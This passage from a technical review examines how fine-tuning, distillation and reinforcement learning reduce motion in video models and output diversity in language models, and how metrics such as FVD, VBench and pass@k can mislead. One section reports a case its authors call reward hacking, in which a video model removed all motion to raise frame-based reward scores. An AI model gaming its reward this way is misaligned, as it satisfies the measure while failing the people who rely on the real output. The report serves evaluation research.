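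FVD normally uses I3D, an action-recognition network. Lee and Kim recount that in 2024 Ge and colleagues tested how sensitive FVD is to motion by distorting real videos in two ways. In one set, the distortion was the same in every frame of a clip. In the other, it was equally severe but changed from frame to frame, which made the clip flicker. A motion-sensitive metric should have penalised the flickering set much more heavily, but FVD with I3D penalised it only slightly more. Replacing I3D with VideoMAE-v2, a network trained on unlabelled video, made the metric more sensitive to flicker.

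Lee and Kim rebuilt the two sets from 2,048 clips of human actions and applied their directional decomposition of the Fréchet distance. With motion blur as the distortion, the flickering set's FVD was 1.41 times the steady set's at the mildest level and only 1.07 times at the harshest. They then found the ten directions along which the steady distortion moved the features most, and the ten along which the added flicker moved them most. The table shows the share of the flickering set's distance from real video that lies along each group.

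| Feature network and distortion | Appearance directions | Flicker directions |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, motion blur | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| I3D, elastic warping | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE-v2, motion blur | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| VideoMAE-v2, elastic warping | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The two groups of directions overlap, so the shares in a row can add up to more than 1. For both distortions, the order of the appearance and flicker shares reverses between I3D and VideoMAE-v2. The reversal is clearest along the single top direction with motion blur, where the shares for appearance and flicker are 0.33 and 0.02 in I3D, and 0.06 and 0.47 in VideoMAE-v2.

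The evidence is weaker for an actual generator. Lee and Kim repeated the analysis on clips from ModelScope, an open text-to-video model, using the motion-blur directions. With I3D, the appearance share was 0.29 and the flicker share was 0.15. With VideoMAE-v2, both were about 0.10. The flicker share was lower with VideoMAE-v2 but larger relative to appearance, which Lee and Kim describe as a shift toward flicker. The two shares add up to 0.44 with I3D and 0.19 with VideoMAE-v2, so these probes account for less than half of ModelScope's distance with either network.

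The flicker tests also add change between frames, whereas fine-tuning SVD removed it. A network that hardly reacts to added flicker might still react to lost motion. Ye and colleagues cite the flicker findings to argue that their good FVD scores are misleading, and the near-perfect correlation with appearance makes that plausible. A more direct test would be to freeze real clips at their first frame and calculate FVD with both networks.

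### Scores that improve when a clip freezes

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TSD*, used frozen clips to test VBench, not FVD. They scored 240 clips from a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, then rescored them with every frame replaced by the first, and again with the original frames in random order.

| VBench dimension | Original | Frozen | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
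| Background consistency | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| Freedom from flicker | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.908 |
| Motion smoothness | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.915 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.600 |
| Imaging quality | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Dynamic degree | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Freezing the clips improved the four dimensions that depend on similarity between frames, including motion smoothness, and left picture quality about the same. Only dynamic degree got worse, and shuffling the frames raises it to 0.97. A plain average of the first six rows ranks the frozen clips first (0.882, against 0.860 for the originals). Adding dynamic degree puts the frozen clips last but the shuffled ones first, with 0.852 against 0.836. VBench's official total uses different weights, so these averages only illustrate the problem. An average of per-sample scores can favour a collapsed model, and adding one dimension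 doesn't necessarily fix this.

Yang and colleagues met the same problem when they distilled the Wan2.1 model into a much smaller student that needs only four denoising steps. They used distribution matching distillation (DMD), which pushes the student's distribution of clips toward the teacher's. Between 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, the student's frames got sharper while its dynamic degree fell from 0.76 to 0.17, averaged over three runs. The teacher's was 0.69. With dynamic degree left out, the VBench total is 84.2 for the nearly static student and 81.5 for a student trained with their remedy, which penalises clips that vary too little over time. But viewers shown clips from the nearly static student and from a refined version of the remedy gave the refined version 95% of the votes for motion and 88% for visual quality.

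*MoGAN* (2025) reports a milder case, in which DMD cut a smaller Wan2.1 model from 50 steps to three. Smoothness improved from 98.0% to 98.8% and image quality from 0.66 to 0.69, while dynamic degree fell from 0.83 to 0.73.

It is less clear why the motion disappears. Yang and colleagues split each clip into its average frame and each frame's deviation from that average. They added noise to clips and had the teacher reconstruct them in one step. The coarse content of the average frame came back at nearly full strength even under heavy noise, but the deviations shrank to as little as 0.45 of their original size. As with the ball behind the screen, the noise hides which way things moved, so the teacher produces an average of the possible motions, in which much of the movement cancels out. DMD trains on the difference between the teacher's reconstruction and that of a second network fitted to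 the student's own clips, which cancels much of the shrinkage. A slight pull toward stillness remained at 1,000 iterations, but Yang and colleagues don't claim that it explains the collapse.

They also found that the teacher's training loss was lower on frozen clips than on the originals, at 0.37 to 0.81 times the original loss depending on the amount of noise. So a low loss doesn't indicate good motion. In an example from *MoGAN*, a jittery clip had a loss of about 0.36 and a more coherent one about 0.39. But the lower loss on static clips can't explain the missing motion after supervised fine-tuning of SVD, because the training clips are fixed and the model can't reduce its loss by picking easier ones. With enough data and capacity, a model trained with the same loss would reproduce whatever motion the clips contain. The missing motion must therefore have another cause, perhaps the small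 dataset or the fact that Ye and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices in some of SVD's layers.

### Sharper driving scenes with too little motion

A forecasting model's output can be compared with the true video, so the conflict between accuracy and realism that Blau and Michaeli proved applies. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (Sharifullin, Jiang and Chew, 2026) trains two small models to predict the view from a car's front camera up to eight seconds ahead, given the current view and the driver's steering and acceleration. One is a regression model that makes a single best guess, and the other is a diffusion model with the same architecture. The paper therefore compares two separately trained models, not one model before and after fine-tuning.

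The per-sample metric is the cosine similarity between the encodings of the predicted and true frames, where higher is better. The population metrics are KID and FID, calculated on frames from 150 driving scenes that neither model had trained on.

| Prediction eight seconds ahead | Cosine similarity | KID | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.471 | 0.375 | 371 |
| Diffusion, uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.294 | 342 |
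| Diffusion, corrected | 0.260 | 0.078 | 163 |
| Halfway between regression and diffusion | 0.316 | 0.084 | 167 |

Regression scores better than the diffusion model on similarity but much worse on KID, because it predicts something close to the average of the possible futures, which looks blurry. The diffusion model generates a recognisable street with plausible cars, but most of them aren't where the real cars were.

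Most of the gap in KID, however, depends on a correction. The diffusion model's encoded frames had a slight colour tint, which Sharifullin and colleagues removed by adjusting the mean and scale of each channel with figures from the training data. Without that step, the diffusion model closes only about a quarter of the gap. The table has no regression model with the same correction, so we can't tell how much of regression's poor KID comes from blur and how much from a simple offset. In the last row, blending the two predictions worsens KID very little and recovers some of the similarity, so a developer can choose a compromise between them.

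KID also compares individual frames, so it doesn't measure how one frame leads to the next. A model that repeated a clean copy of the current view for all eight seconds would score well, because the current view is as realistic as later ones. The diffusion model had drifted partway toward this. Sharifullin and colleagues blurred the frames to remove fine texture, then measured how much the remaining scene changed from one frame to the next. The diffusion model had 0.44 of the true change, less than the blurry regression model's 0.56. In fine texture it had 0.98 of the true change, so its texture flickered about as much as in real video while the street moved much less.

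They trace this to the architecture, which produces every future frame by modifying the same current frame. Training for another 30 epochs with a loss on frame-to-frame change didn't help. A smaller model that predicts two seconds ahead, then starts again from its own prediction, restored the motion to 1.02 times the true change. It didn't fix the realism, because its frames were blurry and became blurrier with each jump.

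### Less motion within clips, or fewer different clips?

Each output of a video model is a whole clip, so a loss of motion is a change in the individual outputs. A per-sample metric such as dynamic degree can detect it even when the clips are varied, as with six clips of six different dogs standing still. A loss of variety across clips is a different fault, which no average of single-clip scores can detect. For example, six clips of the same dog running along the same path have motion but no variety.

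The variance of the frames separates the two, at least roughly. Take $n$ clips for one prompt, each with $T$ frames, and let $x_{it}$ be the features of frame $t$ in clip $i$. With $\bar x_i$ for the average of clip $i$ and $\bar x$ for the average of everything,

$$\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i,t}\lVert x_{it}-\bar x\rVert^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i,t}\lVert x_{it}-\bar x_i\rVert^2}_{\text{change within clips}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert\bar x_i-\bar x\rVert^2}_{\text{variety across clips}}.$$

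Clips of standing dogs contribute only to the second term, while identical clips of running dogs contribute only to the first. The split is imperfect because flicker counts as change within a clip, and the second term misses the difference between a dog running left and a dog running right when their average frames are the same. Measuring how varied the movement is therefore requires comparing the movements themselves.

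Reward training can remove all motion within clips. In *AutoRefiner*, Yu, Hayakawa and colleagues (2025) used three rewards to fine-tune Self-Forcing, a fast video model that generates a clip piece by piece. Two rewards score single frames, one for human preference and one for match with the prompt, and the third scores how well the whole clip matches the prompt. Imaging quality improved from 69.2 to 74.5 and aesthetic quality from 65.8 to 67.3, but motion degree, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 69.4 to 0. The clips also had cartoonish textures. Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking. Frames without motion blur look better individually, so removing motion is an easy way to raise a reward based mostly on single frames.

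The rewards favor still clips only slightly. When Yu and colleagues kept the model unchanged and selected the best of five candidates for each piece of video, the motion degree fell to 63.9. Using these rewards can also increase motion. Training a small add-on to adjust the noise injected partway through sampling, with a penalty for large adjustments, raised the motion degree to 79.2 and slightly improved both quality scores.

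We can't tell from a motion degree of zero whether the clips for one prompt also became more similar, because motionless clips can differ from each other as much as photographs do. The clips probably did become more similar, since in the image experiments, training on HPSv2, an earlier version of one of these rewards, had that effect on images of the same prompt. Testing this would require measuring the diversity of several clips per prompt before and after training.

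In *MAD*, Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison across clips, for ordinary fine-tuning without a reward. They fine-tuned two sizes of LTX, a general video model, on driving videos. Every model generated six clips for each of 1,500 opening scenes, and a separate program estimated the car's path in each clip. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of paths over five seconds. Error is the distance between the real path and the closest of the six.

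| Model | Diversity, 2B | Error, 2B | Diversity, 13B | Error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX, starting checkpoint | 103 cm | 5.42 m | 101 cm | 4.14 m |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68 cm | 5.28 m | 63 cm | 5.83 m |
| MAD | 76 cm | 4.88 m | 101 cm | 3.64 m |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced diversity by about a third in both model sizes. Rahimi and colleagues read this as mode collapse and suspect, but don't test, that the models memorised the training videos. Diversity could also fall if the fine-tuned model generated slower driving, because every path would be shorter and the distances between paths would shrink in proportion. Paths 38% shorter, with the same mix of turns, would produce the whole drop in the 13-billion-parameter model. Dividing the diversity score by the average path length would help distinguish a loss of motion within clips from a loss of variety across them.

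In the smaller model, the error fell slightly, so the narrower set of paths may have left out mostly implausible ones, as one might hope when a general model learns to drive. In the larger model, the error rose by 41%, which is hard to explain if the lost paths were mostly implausible. Rahimi and colleagues' method, MAD, first generates the motion as moving skeletons of cars, people and lane lines, then renders realistic video over them. With the same source of driving videos and the same computing budget, the larger MAD model kept all of the original diversity and had the smallest error, so training on those videos does not have to make the paths so alike.

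## How much of a language model's lost variety is only lost errors?

Some of the paths that Rahimi and colleagues' smaller driving model lost in fine-tuning may have been mistakes. A language model that stops making mistakes will also give less varied outputs, even if it can still solve a problem in as many ways as before, because wrong answers usually differ from each other more than correct ones do. For maths and code, a program can check each answer, so researchers can measure the variety of the correct answers separately.

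In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much of the lost variety was only lost errors in Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of post-training. They found that the share depends heavily on the task.

### What each stage of training removed

The study covers a base model and three lineages trained from it, 13 checkpoints in all, each with about seven billion parameters. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, then direct preference optimization, then RLVR. The Instruct models answer directly and went through the same three stages, with examples from a wider range of sources. The developers made the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement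 learning straight to the base model.

Each model wrote 16 outputs per prompt for 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries, maths and code to stories and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and measured the diversity of the final answers with four metrics. Lexical diversity counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length. Semantic diversity is the average cosine distance between the outputs' embeddings from SBERT, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings, so it isn't independent evidence. Logical diversity comes from a classifier that estimates whether one output implies or contradicts another.

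The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row needs care because that lineage started from the Think lineage's fine-tuned checkpoint, not the base model. Diversity fell by 62 points in the first round of supervised fine-tuning and recovered by 24 in the second, so the same kind of training both removed variety and restored some of it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since the two teachers behind the Think examples probably write more alike than the many sources behind the Instruct examples. That's plausible, but they didn't vary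 the number of teachers on its own.

RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety, but also most of its errors. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model got 56% right at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The table's figure of 93% for RL-Zero's variety is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning would preserve variety in a model that it improved a lot.

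Quality and variety diverged most on WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts from Reddit. A language model acting as judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different kinds of story among 16 written for one prompt, fell about 63%, from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge compared one story from each model at a time, so a model could win nearly every comparison by reusing the same plot.

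### Variety among correct answers

To separate lost errors from lost solutions, Karouzos and colleagues calculate semantic diversity twice: $D_a$ uses all 16 outputs and $D_c$ only the correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $a$. Then on average

$$D_a=a^2D_c+2a(1-a)D_{cw}+(1-a)^2D_w,$$

where $D_{cw}$ is the average distance between a correct and a wrong answer, and $D_w$ the average distance between two wrong ones. If wrong answers are far from correct ones and from each other, $D_a$ falls as accuracy improves, even if $D_c$ stays the same.

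In this example, a problem has two correct methods and five possible errors. The distance between two answers is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ.

| Model | Method A | Method B | Each of five errors | $D_a$ | $D_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.825 | 0.50 |
| Errors gone, methods balanced | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Errors gone, one method dominant | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
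| Errors kept, one method gone | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0.70 | 0 |

Removing the errors and keeping both methods in balance lowers $D_a$ by 0.325 and leaves $D_c$ unchanged, so all the lost variety was errors. If one method also becomes dominant, $D_a$ falls by 0.645 and $D_c$ by 0.32. Karouzos and colleagues divide the fall in $D_c$ by the fall in $D_a$, so they would call about half of the fall in $D_a$ genuine narrowing.

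That ratio can exceed 100%, so it isn't a true share. In the last row, $D_c$ falls by 0.5 but $D_a$ falls by only 0.125, so the ratio is 400%. A model that loses a method but keeps its errors can look almost as varied as before when measured by $D_a$.

Six of the 15 tasks have answers that a program can check. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements, the study puts genuine narrowing at 83% of the drop. The figure is 57% to 64% for three sets of maths problems, 38% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% for HumanEval, the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. The study's average scores for the final Think model give higher ratios:

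| Task | $D_a$, base → Think | $D_c$, base → Think | Fall in $D_c$ ÷ fall in $D_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.062 | 0.119 → 0.059 | 71% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 | 71% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |

A different choice of checkpoints or problems could explain the gap. Either way, most of the loss on IFEval was among correct outputs. For MBPP, the two calculations give different answers about whether the model lost mostly errors or mostly working solutions, so I wouldn't rely much on the 38%.

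IFEval's high figure also makes sense because its checks cover requirements such as format, so texts with very different content can all pass. A rambling answer that meets the requirements counts as correct, so some of the variety the Think model lost there may still have been bad writing.

The method also needs at least two correct answers to a problem to calculate $D_c$. The base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its $D_c$ comes from at most 23 problems, probably the easiest. The Think model solved 96% at least once. The figure of less than 10% is therefore based on different sets of problems for the two models. Using only problems that both models solved at least twice would fix this, but the sample would be small.

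Removing the reasoning traces also makes the outputs less comparable, because the base model's output contains all its working while the Think model's contains only the final write-up. If the Think model tried several methods in its traces but wrote them up in the same way, $D_c$ would not capture the difference.

### Does turning off the reasoning restore variety?

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points and semantic diversity stayed at about 0.05. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning doesn't restore diversity on any task.

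Their own scores for summaries contradict the second part. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, semantic diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. But the summaries also got much worse, with their win rate against reference summaries falling from 38% to 13% on TL;DR and from 98% to 50% on the news articles. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have been errors, but without an automatic way to check summaries, we can't split them by correctness to confirm this.

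Varied errors do help with majority voting. When the base model answers each GSM8K problem 16 times and the most common answer is chosen, its accuracy rises from 56% to 80%, while the Think model gains only 0.4 points. The base model likely gains because its wrong answers are scattered while its correct ones agree. Karouzos and colleagues link the gain to variety among correct answers, but voting counts only the final number, so correct solutions with different wording count as the same answer. Even with voting, the base model remains well below the Think model's 93%.

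### Several answers in one, and more answers that work

An older study, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024), attributes most of the lost variety to better quality. It compared Llama 2 with its chat version on open-ended questions. On 434 controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412, and the chat model's answers to the same question shared more of their words. The base model usually argued for yes or no, while the chat model much more often presented both sides. GPT-4 tended to rate base answers as unhelpful when they contained something the chat answer lacked.

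A single long answer can contain the variety of several short ones. This could explain part of Olmo 3's 78% loss of semantic diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, because two answers that both list every side will have similar embeddings. It can't explain the loss on WritingPrompts, since a story doesn't normally contain several alternative plots.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count how many different usable outputs a model produces. They gave Llama models 108 open-ended programming tasks and drew 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs are the same if they return the same results. One version of their metric is

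$$\frac{\text{number of distinct valid programs}}{\text{number of programs drawn}}.$$

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 6 are valid and all 6 are different. A preference-tuned model also writes 32, of which 24 are valid but only 12 of those are distinct. Measured as the share of all 32 programs that are both valid and distinct, the preference-tuned model scores 0.375 and the base model 0.19, even though half of the preference-tuned model's valid programs are duplicates. In the actual results, preference-tuned models also produced more effective variety than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they repeated themselves more than the supervised models did when only valid programs were counted.

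Someone who draws 32 programs and throws away the broken ones gets more choice from the preference-tuned model, but someone who already has a good way to filter a very large number of samples may do better with a model that repeats itself less.

### More words, fewer stories

Different diversity metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same outputs. The table shows all four of Karouzos and colleagues' metrics on WritingPrompts.

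| WritingPrompts | Base | Instruct | Think | RL-Zero, maths reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Logical diversity | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Wins against base | – | 97.3% | 97.3% | 49.9% |

The Think model's stories are more than three times as varied as the base model's on the lexical metric, but they have lost 63% of their variety on the semantic metric and almost none on the logical metric. A participant in the study *Beyond One Output* (2026) described a similar case, in which a model might write many plots but always about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether those stories count as varied depends on whether the reader cares about plots or names. *Beyond One Output* points out that natural language has no agreed unit of variation.

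Part of the lexical gain may have little to do with variety between stories. The metric pools all 16 outputs, so repeating a phrase within a single story also lowers the score. Base models often get stuck in such loops at low temperatures, and the study sampled at 0.6. Raising the base model's temperature to 1.0 improved its lexical score by about half, from 0.23 to 0.36, but its semantic score only from 0.54 to 0.59. If loops explain the low lexical score, fine-tuning improved it partly by removing another kind of error.

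The Think model's lexical diversity improved on 10 of the 15 tasks and worsened on the other five, including GSM8K and both sets of programming problems.

Other models show the same reversal. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, found that instruction-tuned models had higher lexical diversity but lower syntactic and semantic diversity than their base models. They took one output for each of many prompts, so their result describes variation across prompts. In Shypula and colleagues' creative-writing test, preference-tuned models also had higher lexical diversity than base models, but a language model judged pairs of their stories to be more alike. When the researchers weighted the judged difference by the quality of both stories, the preference-tuned models again scored higher than the base models.

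This affects which remedy a developer chooses. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) cite evidence that a higher sampling temperature mainly adds lexical variety. They instead joined the lower layers of a fine-tuned model to the upper layers of its base model. The merged model had more semantic diversity than the fine-tuned model at almost every join point they tried, and in most settings it offered a better trade-off between diversity and quality than changing the temperature did.

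### Comparing a model with its target

All the comparisons so far use another model as the standard. The collision ratio of Skobelev and colleagues instead uses a target distribution, such as people's answers to a survey. The ratio is above 1 for mode collapse and below 1 for over-dispersion.

They ask whether supervised fine-tuning on a limited sample favours either fault. Let $p$ be the target's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the fitted model's, which vary from one training run to another. With $b=\mathbb{E}[q]-p$ for the average bias, the expected ratio is

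$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\underbrace{\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\lVert b\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{2\,p^\top b}_{\text{alignment}}\Big].$$

The variance and the squared bias can't be negative, so they can only increase the measured collapse. Suppose the target gives two answers equal probability, and half the training runs produce a 70:30 split while the other half produce 30:70. The average of the models matches the target exactly, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58, which is 1.16 times the target's 0.50.

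The alignment term can be positive or negative. If the target is 80:20 and every run produces 60:40, the squared bias adds 0.08 to the collision probability and the alignment term subtracts 0.24. The ratio of the model's collision probability to the target's is 0.76, so the model is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues measured the three terms by training 10,000 small transformers on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. In one language, the models started from random weights, and they were too varied with the smallest datasets and too narrow with most larger ones. In the other, the models started with a preference for 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, their expected ratio was about 4.5, of which variance between runs contributed 3.9. Each model really was narrow, but the tokens it favoured depended largely on chance.

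A second result limits how far the model's diversity can be from the target's:

$$|C_k(p)-C_k(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The proof uses the fact that a collision probability is the average similarity of two independent outputs, where similarity lies between 0 and 1. The two collision probabilities therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of output pairs. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and the KL divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single outputs.

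Supervised fine-tuning reduces this KL divergence when it improves the loss on new data, so a model that fits well enough must have roughly the right diversity. But a model with the right diversity can still fit badly. For example, a model that splits its answers 20:80 when the target is 80:20 has a collision ratio of exactly 1.

The bound is mostly uninformative for long outputs, because the divergence adds up over tokens and the bound is useful only when the total is below 1. An excess loss of 0.01 per token over 300 tokens gives a total of 3. The optimum of preference training also needn't match the target, so more data can bring the model closer to that optimum without closing the gap between the optimum and the target.

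### Survey answers and programs

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small models on human data. Unlike Olmo 3's base models, these had already been instruction-tuned. For three opinion surveys, the prompt described a person's background and asked a question with lettered options, and the target was the spread of answers from real respondents with that background. For CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest entries, the target was the accepted Python programs. The similarity of two programs depended on how many edits would turn one's syntax tree into the other's.

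The table gives median collision ratios. GSS and ANES are American surveys, and WVS covers many countries.

| Starting checkpoint | GSS | WVS | ANES | CodeNet | CodeNet after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

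After training on all the survey data, every median ratio was between 0.99 and 1.02. The models also gave answers in more accurate proportions, since the distance between their answers and the respondents' fell in all 12 cases. The ratios were between 1.03 and 1.08 for respondents whose answers the researchers hadn't used for training or for monitoring it. The questions were the same, though, so the result doesn't show that a model would match people's variety on a new question.

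Fine-tuning on a small dataset could initially move a model further from the human level. The smaller Qwen model started at almost exactly the human level on the GSS, but its ratio rose to 2.22 before coming back down. With more than about 3,000 examples, all the medians stayed within 10% of 1. A developer who stopped at a small dataset might have concluded that supervised fine-tuning causes collapse.

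The CodeNet results are less certain. The larger Qwen model writes out its reasoning by default, so the 1,024-token limit may have cut off many of its programs. Only 13.5% of its outputs were readable as Python before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7% afterwards. The ratio leaves out the unreadable outputs, but it includes programs that run and give wrong answers, while the human programs are all accepted solutions. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety could therefore come from errors, and applying the split by correctness to the same outputs would show how much.

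### Less varied than what?

The smaller Qwen model became about a fifth less varied on CodeNet, which brought it closer to the human level. Gemma 3 became more varied and also got closer. Evidence that a model is less diverse than its base model therefore doesn't establish that it is less diverse than the target.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models capture the diversity of human speakers in Reddit conversations and that instruction-tuned models don't. If the aim is to simulate those speakers, losing the base model's variety is a real loss. But in school maths, much of the base model's variety consists of wrong answers, so it is a poor standard for how varied a fine-tuned model should be.

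A base model's diversity also depends on how the evaluator samples from it. Olmo 3's base model had an average semantic diversity of 0.368 at the recommended temperature of 1.0 and 0.323 at the study's temperature of 0.6. The prompt format matters too. Sumita and colleagues gave all their models plain text without the usual chat format, and the fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 then scored worse than its base model on translation and summaries.

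Olmo 3's stories remain the hardest case. The fine-tuned models clearly write fewer kinds of story than the base model, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't compare either with human writers. WritingPrompts includes human-written stories, so an evaluator could calculate the same semantic diversity for them on prompts that have several. If the human stories for a prompt are about as diverse as the base model's, fine-tuning has removed variety that readers would otherwise get. If they are much less diverse, some of the base model's variety probably came from stories that strayed from the prompt.

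## Is it real when a reasoning model gains at one attempt and loses at many?

When a program can pick out a correct answer from many attempts at a maths or code problem, a base model's wrong answers do little harm, and the useful metric is pass@k. Models trained with RLVR usually beat their base models at one attempt, but the base models often overtake them when $k$, the number of attempts, is large. Researchers disagree about whether this reversal is a real loss, a side effect of lucky guesses, or noise.

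### More accurate, but on fewer problems

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared public RLVR models with their base models on maths, code and problems with pictures, drawing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its RLVR version at 128 attempts.

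They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and tested it during training. The table gives percentages for the training problems and for new problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
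| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4. That looks like overfitting as well as narrowing.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR adds no new solutions and only makes the base model's existing ones more likely. In the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RLVR model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Raising the RLVR model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's didn't close the gap, so reduced randomness doesn't fully explain it. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger teacher beat its base model at every $k$.

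The loss is less consistent than their summary suggests. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, the models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on the new problems. All six scored higher on MATH500, an easier set, by up to 1.2 points.

### Longer training, valid reasoning and lucky guesses

One reply is that most RLVR runs are too short. ProRL, a paper on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, argues that prolonged training on varied tasks does expand the range of problems a model can solve.

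Another reply is that pass@k counts a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Wen and colleagues propose a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if the reasoning and the answer are both correct. Its proponents argue that RLVR makes valid reasoning more common and that the apparent loss is an artefact of pass@k.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning themselves. For each problem that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they looked for at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On GSM8K, they found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RLVR model's 25. On AIME 2024, they found one for five of the base model's six, leaving out an ambiguous case, and four of the RLVR model's six. So guessing alone doesn't explain most of these successes. But a problem passed if a single chain of reasoning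 was valid, so the check doesn't measure what share of the correct answers came from valid reasoning.

Guessing can raise pass@k substantially when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved every one. Picking among the 30 answers at random would give a pass@1 of 3% and a pass@128 of 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get only 12% at 128 attempts, but 64% at 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same. Their code results are even less vulnerable to guessing, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

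Dragoi and colleagues propose a metric with an explicit standard of reliability. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau.$$

Pass@1 weights every threshold equally, but pass@128 puts more than 92% of its weight on thresholds below 2%, so it depends almost entirely on whether a model can solve a problem occasionally.

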